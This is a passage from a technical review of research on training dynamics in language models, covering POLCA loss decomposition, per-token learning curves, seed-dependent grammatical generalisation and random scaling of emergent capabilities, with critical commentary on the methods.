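3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction, set aside the tokens whose projected loss rose. Group the others by the shape of their curves, leaving out any that don't fit a group.
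4. **Look for hidden breakthroughs.** Use the break formula from the BERT study to find when each curve accelerates most. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date comes after the overall loss has flattened out.

As an example of the second step, suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction and 0.05 along another between two checkpoints. If a token's loss has a slope of −2 in the first direction and +3 in the second, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15. The token's exact loss, which is its ordinary loss before splitting, falls by only 0.05.

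Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that adds three-digit numbers. They used 50 directions and 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. When they clustered the exact loss curves, the groups largely matched each digit's position in the answer (thousands, hundreds, tens or units). The positions were easy to separate because the model learned them at different times. The clusters did not separate digits that needed a carry from digits that didn't.

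POLCA did separate them. The table's first results column gives the highest share of carries in any cluster. The researchers counted only clusters in which most of the carries went to the tens or hundreds column, since a carry to the thousands column just puts a 1 at the front. The last two rows are controls.

| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
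|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with directions found from shuffled checkpoints | 85.6% | 30.4% |

With random digits, 45% of tens columns and 49.5% of hundreds columns receive a carry, so a cluster with 51.4% carries is close to chance, while a cluster with 97.3% is far above it. That second cluster contained 74% of the relevant carries, excluding digits the clustering left out.

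For English, they trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They discarded 4 of the initial 30 directions because the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one such cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering on exact loss found only a relatively simple skill, completing nouns several tokens long, and revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

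Along one direction, the loss for some clusters changed in opposite ways. At times it fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as "the capital" does in "Paris, the capital", and rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. At other times, the pattern reversed. The exact loss curves for these clusters were smooth.

### Could the hidden breakthroughs be artefacts?

Clustering can return groups even when the data have no meaningful ones. The addition experiment has a good check against this, because the researchers labelled the carries separately and the clustering algorithm had no access to the labels. A cluster that is 97% carries must therefore reflect something about how the model adds.

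However, POLCA had many more chances than exact loss to find a good cluster, because it clustered the digits again for each direction and the table reports only the best cluster. The random directions reached 90.2%, although their best clusters missed more of the carries. Most of the improvement over exact loss therefore seems to come from splitting the loss and searching many directions, and choosing high-curvature directions seems to add a little.

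Finding the carries also doesn't show that the model learned to carry suddenly. Two digits that need a carry probably depend on many of the same weights, so their projected losses would move together whether the model learned carrying all at once or over thousands of steps.

The evidence for suddenness is in the last column of the table. Random directions gave hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters, compared with 35.5% for POLCA, and Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that random directions can't reveal breakthroughs late in training. But the definition of a hidden breakthrough sets a condition only on its date, not its size. Since the break formula always returns a step, a small late fluctuation could count. The paper also prints the formula without the sign change needed for a falling loss. As printed, it dates the end of a drop instead of the start, so a drop that began before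 the overall loss flattened could count as hidden.

Another possible problem is that POLCA picks directions throughout training, so the ones it picks late may be ones where something happens late. None of the controls rules this out. A useful test would be to run POLCA on a model known to learn gradually, such as the single-layer network in Saxe and colleagues' theory, whose learning never speeds up. Any hidden breakthroughs POLCA found there would be artifacts of the method.

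The English results are harder to assess because nobody had labelled the skills in advance. The automatic labels used the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of a cluster, and the researchers refined the descriptions by hand using the ten most typical examples. A few parts of speech are very common in English, so some random groups of tokens would also pass this test. The figure of 22 directions would be more informative if compared with the number for random groups. The test also detects only grammatical patterns, so it would miss a cluster organised by meaning.

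Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a natural category, where "the model either knows the concept or doesn't know it". This conclusion relies on the second premise of Saphra's argument, that sudden learning reveals all-or-nothing rules. They could test this premise directly for carrying. Just after the breakthrough, a model that has learned the whole concept should carry correctly in every column and for every pair of digits, while a model that has learned part of it would carry correctly for only some combinations.

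### Gradual refinement and forgetting

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, describe learning as more gradual. They trained five 124-million-parameter models from different seeds and tracked the loss on a million tokens not seen in training.

The models first learned word frequencies. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", commas or full stops. By 1,000 steps they were repeating common phrases, and 86.5% of their outputs contained "of the first". The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of *n*-gram models, which predict a word from how often it has followed the previous *n* − 1 words. The language models were most similar to a 1-gram model at around step 1,000, and then to 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. According to Chang and colleagues, the models spend the rest of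 training gradually refining their predictions for less common sequences, as they make better use of longer contexts.

That description is about predictions in general, but the loss on an individual token often rose or fell suddenly, and at similar points in different runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Chance events in a single run can't explain changes that recur across seeds. Chang and colleagues think a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

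"Sudden" is relative here too, because the researchers saved checkpoints every 100 steps at the start but only every 25,000 by the end. A late change that looks abrupt could have taken 25,000 of the million training steps.

They also found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. The quantization model predicts this, but so would almost any theory of gradual learning, since models get more training on frequent tokens.

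The sudden rises in loss are more of a problem for the quantization model, in which a new quantum can only improve predictions. Chang and colleagues picked out 269 tokens that were among both the 5% with the most forgetting and the 5% that the models predicted best by the end. For 92% of them, the loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits at some point and later recovered. After a rise of that size, the model gives the correct token less than a fifth of its earlier probability.

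Forgetting of this kind can happen even if learning is discrete. A model could suddenly learn a general rule, wrongly apply it to an exception, and then learn the exception. Saxe and colleagues' network made a similar mistake when it predicted for a while that salmon can fly, and the opposing noun-phrase clusters in POLCA may be another case. But to predict a model's loss on each token, researchers would need to know how its skills interfere with one another, as well as which skills it has acquired so far.

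The point in training at which a model learns a concept can also depend on what the researcher measures. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties of text, such as parts of speech and types of name, during the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used probes to find the directions in the models' internal activity that carry each property. They then measured how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the activity along those directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the result for probes trained on random labels. They call this measure Concept Energy.

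Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The order was less clear when the researchers dated each property by when half of its total Concept Energy had accumulated. By that measure, in both models, Concept Energy came before the probe's improvement for 4 properties, at the same time for 5 and after it for 3. The checkpoints were also far apart, each with roughly twice as many training steps as the one before.

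A probe's accuracy usually rose once and then levelled off, but Concept Energy had more than one peak in about 45% of the curves for individual layers. The researchers suggest that a model may learn some concepts at several points in training, or need continual reinforcement to keep them. Concept Energy can't confirm this, because the loss can be sensitive to a concept the model is using even when the model isn't changing. Concept Energy also squares the gradients, so two examples that push the weights in opposite directions both add to it even when their effects cancel out. Still, when Concept Energy rises again after a probe's accuracy has levelled off, the probe's single rise is not enough to show that the model has finished learning the concept.

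## Grammar rules that a model applies everywhere or nowhere

A sudden gain doesn't show how widely a model applies what it learned. To find out, researchers train models on sentences that fit two different rules, then test them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, did this with 50 random seeds for each training set, enough to see whether the results fall into groups. (A preprint appeared in 2024 as *Sometimes I am a Tree*.)

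### Two tasks, each with two possible rules

They used two tasks from *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), which had tried them on older kinds of network. In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb ("do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. In tense inflection, the model puts a past-tense sentence into the present, so it has to choose between forms like "smile" and "smiles". Here the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun.

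| Task | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation, ambiguous | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
| Question formation, unambiguous | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Tense inflection, ambiguous | My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | The same |
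| Tense inflection, unambiguous | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. |

The training data and the in-distribution test contain only ambiguous examples, which a model can get right with either rule. The out-of-distribution test contains only unambiguous examples.

On question formation, researchers usually score only the first word of the answer, because models often make unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, while one that follows the linear rule scores 0% because it always puts the wrong auxiliary first. Choosing among the four auxiliaries at random would give 25%, so 0% is as systematic as 100%. A model could also score 0% by starting every question with some other wrong word, but McCoy and colleagues found that most of their models began with one of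 the two auxiliaries in the sentence more than 98% of the time.

A score of 100% shows that a model treats all the test sentences alike, but not which rule it uses. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues point out in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) that a model could pass a test like this by moving the last auxiliary. The training data for question formation rule that out, since the last auxiliary in the table's first sentence is "do" and the right answer begins with "Does". But a model could still ignore the first auxiliary after "who" or "that" and move the first remaining one to the front. This gives the right question for both statements in the table without representing the sentence as a tree. The hierarchical rule is the most natural description of what a model with a perfect score does, but not the only one.

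### Equally accurate models that generalise differently

Researchers already knew that the random seed can greatly affect results on such tests. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of their recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes a sentence one word at a time. For one of these networks, copies that differed only in their seed ranged from 17% to 90% accuracy on the unambiguous questions.

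McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found something similar in a model trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT (trained it further on a specific task) 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The models scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Many had evidently learned to label a sentence as following from any other sentence that contains its words.

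The length of training also affects which rule transformers follow on the question task. Earlier studies concluded that they follow the linear rule, but those studies ended training once in-distribution accuracy stopped improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the unambiguous questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to a little under 90% by the end. They call this late change structural grokking. In the grokking that Nanda and colleagues studied, a model moves from memorised answers to a general method, whereas here it moves from one general rule to another.

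Most of the ten seeds eventually passed 80% in models of medium depth, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest models.

Murty and colleagues describe the improvement as gradual, but their curves are averages over ten seeds. Like a smooth loss curve, these averages could hide sudden switches, here occurring at different times in different runs. Each run has to be examined separately to tell whether the improvement is gradual or sudden.

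### How the training data favour one rule

Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection. They trained the models for 300,000 steps with a vocabulary of 72 words. Accuracy on the in-distribution test reached 100% and stayed stable for every seed and training set, so the runs differed only in their accuracy on the unambiguous sentences.

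The data differed in how many center-embedded sentences they contained. A sentence is center-embedded when one clause interrupts another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

The training questions can't include center-embedded sentences, because the answers would reveal the right rule. But the models also train on a second task, repeating statements, which can have any structure. When Qin and colleagues left out this copying task, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule. The result was the same when the models copied only right-branching statements. When they copied only center-embedded ones, they strongly favoured the hierarchical rule, although their training included no examples of turning such statements into questions.

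This is likely because a language model learns to predict every word it reads, including the words of the statement. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is next to its verb, so the model can predict the verb just from which words tend to follow which. In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the model can predict "are" reliably only by keeping track of "keys" while matching "bear" with "uses".

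In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with five different objectives. Only ordinary language modelling, which counts the loss on every word, gave good results on all five grammar tasks. Models often failed when the loss counted only the words of the answer. Even with language modelling, average accuracy on unambiguous sentences was about 76% for both question formation and tense inflection, because models trained from some random seeds did much worse than others.

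In tense inflection, the noun that distracts the model can be in a prepositional phrase ("The keys to the cabinet") or a relative clause ("The keys that unlock the cabinet"). Both kinds of sentence can be ambiguous, so no copying task is necessary. Qin and colleagues varied the share of sentences with relative clauses, which are center-embedded, from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance after prepositional phrases and near chance after relative clauses. Once the share reached 50%, most seeds did well on both.

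### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Some runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule even with data that favoured it. To see why, Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the unambiguous sentences every 2,000 steps and calculated each run's total variation, which is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

total variation = (1/*n*) × sum of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

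Here *n* is the number of changes. The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. The table applies the formula to four invented runs with six checkpoints each.

| Run | Accuracy at each checkpoint | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Steady climb | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Swings | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
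| Constant partial success | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first two runs have the same total variation, so the measure doesn't show whether a model learned its rule suddenly. In a real run, with about 150 checkpoints, a single change from 0% to 100% adds less than 0.01 to the total variation. A model can therefore go through structural grokking and still count as stable. A model that stays at 60% can also count as stable, and gradual learning should produce many models like that.

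Qin and colleagues trained models on five mixtures of copied statements, from entirely center-embedded to 99% right-branching. In all five, every stable run on question formation ended at 100% or 0%, and the mixture affected which was more likely. When about 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some seeds produced stable runs at 100% and others at 0%. Runs with higher total variation tended to end further from both extremes. Tense inflection gave a similar pattern on sentences with prepositional phrases.

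In runs on the original training data, out-of-distribution accuracy always fell to 0% first, which means that all the models began with the linear rule. Accuracy then started to rise, and in many runs it swung widely for the rest of training, while the loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. Some seeds never settled, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell throughout training.

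Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

### Memorised sentence structures

Stable runs end at an extreme only if the training sentences are varied enough. Qin and colleagues measured the diversity of a training set by counting its distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have no words in common, but they have the same tree, so they count as one. Each training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements, and only the number of distinct trees among the statements changed. For each level of diversity, they again trained 50 seeds and counted a run as committed to a rule if it ended above 95% or below 5%.

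| Distinct trees among the statements | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Training was stable, but models did not commit to a rule |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swung during training, and seeds gave inconsistent results |
| 50 or more | Training was stable, and models reliably followed the hierarchical rule |

Models trained on sentences with only one tree applied the hierarchical rule to new sentences with that tree or a similar one. Accuracy fell as a sentence's tree differed more from the training one, down to about 25%, the level of guessing. Qin and colleagues call this memorisation. The models had memorised structures rather than sentences, since they still applied the rule when the words changed. When the training data had five trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to that data.

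Models also needed varied data to learn the linear rule. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching statements and varied the trees in the remaining 1%. They found the same three patterns, except that diverse data now led to the linear rule. When they removed the last 1%, accuracy rose from 0% to about 25%. Models that had never seen a center-embedded sentence apparently had no rule for one, not even the linear rule of moving the first auxiliary.

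A calculation by Ahuja and colleagues suggests why variety matters. They wrote several grammars for a simplified agreement task and scored each on how simple it is and how probable it makes the training sentences. Both parts of the score are logarithms of probabilities, so they are added together, and the total closest to zero is best. The linear grammar is based on word order, the tree grammar builds phrases, and the loosest grammar lets any type of word follow any other.

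| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Loosest | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better, but it needs 63 rules and the tree grammar needs only 38, so the tree grammar has a much better overall score. With only 12 types, the loosest grammar scores best because the data have too little structure to justify a more elaborate one. Gradient descent doesn't choose between grammars this way, so the calculation shows only which explanation would be reasonable, and it can't explain why different seeds give different results.

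### How well this supports categorical learning

This is the most direct evidence so far for Saphra's first premise, that a model either has a rule or lacks it, with few stable cases in between. The test clearly distinguishes the two rules, there are enough seeds to reveal clusters, and a model that settled at 60% would have counted as stable.

The unstable runs are a third kind of outcome. Qin and colleagues say that accuracy is clearly bimodal only when they exclude these runs. This doesn't contradict the premise, which concerns stable cases. But anyone who uses a model has a single checkpoint, and if it comes from an unstable run, the model may lack the rule at that checkpoint and have it 2,000 steps later.

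The memorising models are a more serious exception because they are stable. They apply the hierarchical rule to some structures and guess on others. If this counted as having a narrower rule, any pattern of success would count as a rule, and the claim that models learn rules categorically would be compatible with any result. The tense-inflection models trained on 5% center-embedded sentences also fit the claim poorly. Most of them favoured the nearest noun after a prepositional phrase and had no clear preference after a relative clause.

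The scoring method could also make a graded preference look categorical, through the threshold effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. If a model gives the main auxiliary a probability of 0.52 and the first auxiliary 0.48 in every test sentence, a small update could take its score from 100% to 0%. This could produce some of the wild swings in the unstable runs. It is less likely to explain the runs that stay at 100% for a long time, since such a slight preference would probably not last through thousands of further updates. Measuring the probability of the main auxiliary at each checkpoint would show how strong the preference is.

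The model may start answering all the test questions correctly at the same time because the sentences are so alike. The training set has 100,000 examples but only 72 distinct words, so a model sees each word more than 10,000 times on average in a single pass through the data, and there are no rare nouns for it to get wrong. In English, a model might apply the rule to "keys" long before it applies it to "phyla", and this experiment could not detect that.

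The researchers also built the data so that exactly two simple rules would fit. This is a sensible way to find out which rule a model prefers, but it makes two clusters much more likely than they would be in a language full of partial regularities and exceptions. Qin and colleagues warn that results from such controlled settings may not hold for larger models or models that learn many tasks.

A model that behaves as if it had one rule can also contain another. Ahuja and colleagues took a question-formation model after 15,000 steps, when it got about 30% of the unambiguous questions right, and searched for attention heads to switch off without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads raised that score to 100%, while switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, though the model still got all the ambiguous questions right. The same search in untrained networks never did better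 than chance. Both subnetworks were still there later in training, when the full model mostly followed the hierarchical rule.

The search used 1% of the test questions to decide which heads to keep. For the second subnetwork, it rewarded wrong answers to those questions, so that subnetwork's score of 0% is weaker evidence than usual that it follows the linear rule. Even so, whether a model "has" a rule seems to depend on whether we look at its behaviour or its parts. When Ahuja and colleagues added training examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, the linear subnetwork disappeared. Ordinary text contains some such examples, so real language models may be less divided between the two rules.

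### Models trained on natural text

Pre-training on ordinary text makes models more likely to use the hierarchical rule. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) concludes that models acquire this preference during pre-training and that architecture alone isn't enough. But the results are much less clear-cut than in the artificial setting.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, pre-trained models on different kinds of text, then fine-tuned each one on ambiguous questions with five seeds. On the unambiguous questions, a model pre-trained on 5 million words of speech to children averaged 73%. The same design averaged 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia, and a smaller one averaged 7%. Standard deviations across seeds were 10 percentage points or less, so each average reflects runs with similar scores rather than a mix of runs at 0% and 100%.

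Mueller and Linzen also averaged over the checkpoints within each run, so that score could reflect a sudden change even though it looks like graded learning. They saved about 15 checkpoints per run, and a model that scored 0% at the first four and 100% at the other eleven would also average 73%. Their other task, turning active sentences into passive ones, is easier to interpret. It also requires a model to choose between a hierarchical and a linear rule, but a model pre-trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia averaged 98% on it and 27% on questions. So that model did not have a general preference for hierarchical rules that it applied to every construction.

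Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on about 8.5 million words of speech to children, and both followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. But their behavior depended on which two auxiliaries the sentence contained. For some pairs, the models usually moved whichever came first. For others, they usually put the same word at the front wherever it had been, and for still others they began with an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence. So these models applied neither rule everywhere. They were also trained on far less text than modern language models, so better-trained models may not behave this way.

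There is also little sign that seeds usually split on grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration. It converts accuracy to a score from 0 to 1 and takes the gap between the best and worst seed. The average gap was 0.061, or about three percentage points of accuracy for models well above chance, and only a tenth of the gaps were larger than 0.16. Large gaps would be common if half of all runs learned a rule and half didn't, though a comparison of three seeds would often miss a rare outcome.

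The 100 fine-tuned BERTs are still the best case of a split in a model that learned from natural text, but their scores are spread out rather than polarised. On the pairs with subject and object swapped, they averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If every model had scored either 0% or 66%, the two ends of the range, the standard deviation would have been about 30. Yet the models do seem to form two groups in another respect. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

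## Why identical training recipes give separate groups of models

Qin and colleagues' grammar models split between two rules even when only the random seed varied. If other abilities split runs in the same way, luck could explain some of the sudden gains that researchers see as models grow. Zhao and colleagues argue for this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In their view, a run either learns such an ability or doesn't, and the probability of learning it changes gradually with model size. Researchers who train one model of each size see only whether each run succeeded, so their results can jump even when the probability rises slowly.

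### Gradual odds, sudden results

Suppose that successful runs average 80% on some test and failed runs average 5%, whatever the size of the model. Larger models differ only in that more of their runs succeed. The mean score is then the chance of success times 80%, plus the chance of failure times 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
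|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.30 | 27.5% | Around 5% |
| Second | 0.45 | 38.8% | Around 5% |
| Third | 0.55 | 46.3% | Around 80% |
| Largest | 0.70 | 57.5% | Around 80% |

The mean rises by at most about 11 points from one size to the next. The most common score jumps by 75 points between the second size and the third, even though the chance of success rises only from 0.45 to 0.55.

This jump depends on the two groups having a similar spread. If the successful runs were spread three times as widely as the failed ones, their peak would be only a third as tall for the same number of runs, and it would be the taller peak only if the chance of success were above 0.75. A score around 5% would then be the most common result at all four sizes, even though 70% of the largest models succeed.

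*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, argues that a single run is likely to score close to the most common result. This is barely true near the crossover, since 45% of runs still fail at the third size. If many researchers each trained one model per size, about 39% of them would get a curve with a single jump from failure to success. About half would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded. So if the published curves for an ability nearly always rise once and stay high, its chance of success probably climbs much faster with model size than in this example, and luck matters less.

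Zhao and colleagues found both jumps and steady climbs in a single experiment. A model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to count from the first to the second. They trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. With the same training data and settings, the curve for seed 93 jumped as model size increased, while the curve for seed 205 rose fairly steadily. The models on each curve have little in common beyond the seed number, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

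### Sums longer than any in training

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size and tested them on 40-digit additions. To make the task easier, they had the models write the answer from right to left and labelled the digits to show which ones belonged in the same column. They varied the number of layers in one set of models and the number of attention heads per layer in the other.

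The smallest models all failed. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top. Larger models reached the top group more often. The split appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so a model may be large enough to learn the task even if a typical run at that size fails.

To measure how quickly the results changed, the researchers used the Wasserstein-2 distance between the scores at each model size and those at the largest. With equal numbers of runs, this is the square root of the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, after sorting each set and pairing the scores in order. If every run of the largest model scored 100% and every run of a smaller one scored either 0% or 100%, the distance would be the square root of the smaller model's failure rate. A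 few successful runs would therefore barely reduce the distance, which would be 1 if no runs succeeded, 0.95 if a tenth did, and 0.71 if half did.

The distance fell sharply between two layers and three, which suggests that the share of successful runs jumped too. Zhao and colleagues call this step an exception to the gradual trend and think it marks the smallest model that can learn the task.

But these are big steps. Going from two layers to three increases the depth by half, and going from one head to two doubles the width. A model can't have two and a half layers, so the experiment can't show whether the change would look sudden on a finer scale. Exactly where the threshold lies is also uncertain, because an appendix lists the two-layer models among those with the clearest split.

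The successful runs also differ from one another. For addition, the researchers counted any run above 20% accuracy as a success, and the average score of these runs rose with model size. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported that extra depth mainly raised the chance of success, while extra width improved the scores of successful runs.

Even if a model succeeds only 30% of the time, it could still be true that each model either firmly knows the method or doesn't. A model that uses a correct method for addition but gets 3% of digits wrong would get only about 30% of 40-digit sums right, if the errors are independent. To distinguish a correct method with occasional errors from an incomplete method, researchers could check whether the errors are random or cluster on particular patterns, such as long chains of carries.

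The counting results give a better reason to look separately at the chance of success and the average score of successful runs. As four-layer models got wider, their overall average score first fell and then recovered, but the average among runs that scored at least 50% kept rising. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

Suppose successful runs average 70%, 80% and 90% at three widths, failed runs average 5%, and the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.8. The overall mean is then 57%, 42.5% and 73%, although the successful runs improve at every step. Other researchers have found that on some language tasks, large models do worse than small ones, but even larger models do better again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changes in the chance of success may explain this too, but they have shown the effect only for counting.

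### Checking the groups on a smoother scale

An exact-match score can make small differences between models look large, so it might also make one continuous spread of models look like two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models with a continuous metric, the maximum token loss. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over the test set.

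They used the worst token's loss because the average over a long answer hides isolated errors. Suppose a model gives 39 digits of a 40-digit answer a probability of 0.99 and the remaining digit 0.01. Its average loss is 0.12, compared with 0.01 for a model that gives all 40 digits a probability of 0.99. Both averages look low, but the maximum token loss is 4.61 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

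The two groups remained. They were more distinct for addition than for counting, where the losses of the failed runs were more spread out.

A histogram can look lumpy by chance, so the researchers also applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of results could plausibly come from a distribution with one peak. The test starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each score. It then finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to the data. The largest remaining gap between the two curves is the dip:

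dip = the smallest possible value, over all single-peaked curves *G*, of the largest gap between *G* and the data

If half the runs score exactly 0% and half exactly 100%, the dip is 0.25, the largest possible value. If only a tenth of the runs are in the second group, the dip is 0.05, so a small group is easy to miss. Statisticians judge whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution, the single-peaked shape that most easily produces false bumps. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a dip that large in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

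This rules out chance, but two peaks can also come from the choice of scale. Inside the model, the preference for one token over another is a log-odds value, which has no upper or lower limit. Converting it to a probability pushes all strong preferences close to 0 or 1.

Suppose that the log odds many training runs give the right answer form a single bell curve, centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 4. Then 29% of the runs would give the right answer a probability below 0.1, and another 29% would give it a probability above 0.9. The remaining 42% would be spread between 0.1 and 0.9, a range eight times as wide as either end. A histogram of the probabilities would have two clear peaks, and the dip test could confirm them, even though the log odds have only one.

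Using loss as well as probability helps a little, because loss separates the very low probabilities, but high probabilities all still give losses near zero. Plotting the log odds for each run would be a stronger check. If that plot also showed a gap between the groups, it would be much harder to describe the runs as varying along a single continuum.

### Multiple-choice questions

Addition and counting are artificial tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the debate over emergence. Training dozens of language models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter model and gave only the last attention layer and the readout of each copy new random weights. They then trained all the weights of each copy on a mixture of news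 articles and multiple-choice questions. The questions made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the mixture.

The finished models formed separate groups in both accuracy and loss. Some groups were visible only in the losses, particularly among the poor performers in the 5% mixture. The researchers found a similar pattern in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, although they could do only 20 runs per mixture at that size, according to an appendix.

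The extra groups are evidence against the metric objection, since a smoother score made the clustering clearer. They also complicate the idea that a model either has an ability or lacks it. The extra groups may exist because the task has steps. A model could first learn that the answer has to be one of four letters, which would lower its loss while leaving its accuracy at chance, and only later learn which letter to choose. Each step might be all-or-nothing, but answering multiple-choice questions would then involve more than one skill.

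The experiment also varied less than "Qwen2.5 with 80 seeds" suggests. All 80 copies started with the same knowledge in their earlier layers and differed only in how they relearned to use it after losing the parts closest to the output. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains on MMLU to the answer format, so the results may show only that a damaged model either recovers the format or doesn't. They don't show that independently trained models would form separate groups with and without knowledge of chemistry.

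The researchers suggest that small models have limited capacity, so the abilities they could learn compete for it, and the random seed affects which ones the model learns. They did not test this by looking for the competing parts inside the Qwen models.

### Why a single peak in training loss proves little

The training losses of 80 runs formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the separate groups are linked to emergent tasks and aren't just due to ordinary training noise.

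The second point is sound. If noise in the overall loss simply carried over to MMLU, a single smooth peak in the loss should not become several peaks in MMLU scores. The first point needs a different comparison, because training loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. Suppose a model has 100 equally important skills to learn, and each run learns each skill independently with a probability of one half. Runs would split into two groups on every skill, but the number of skills learned would have a single peak at 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The average loss would also have a single peak.

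The training loss can be smooth even if runs split into separate groups on almost everything a model learns, for the same reason that it can be smooth even if a model makes many sudden gains. To show that only emergent tasks split the runs into groups, researchers would have to compare MMLU with a narrow test on which performance improves steadily as models grow.

### Grammar models that stay in between

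For their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues returned to question formation. They trained 80 seeds per setting for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had. They varied the number of layers and the share of center-embedded sentences among the statements to be copied, because these sentences favour the hierarchical rule.

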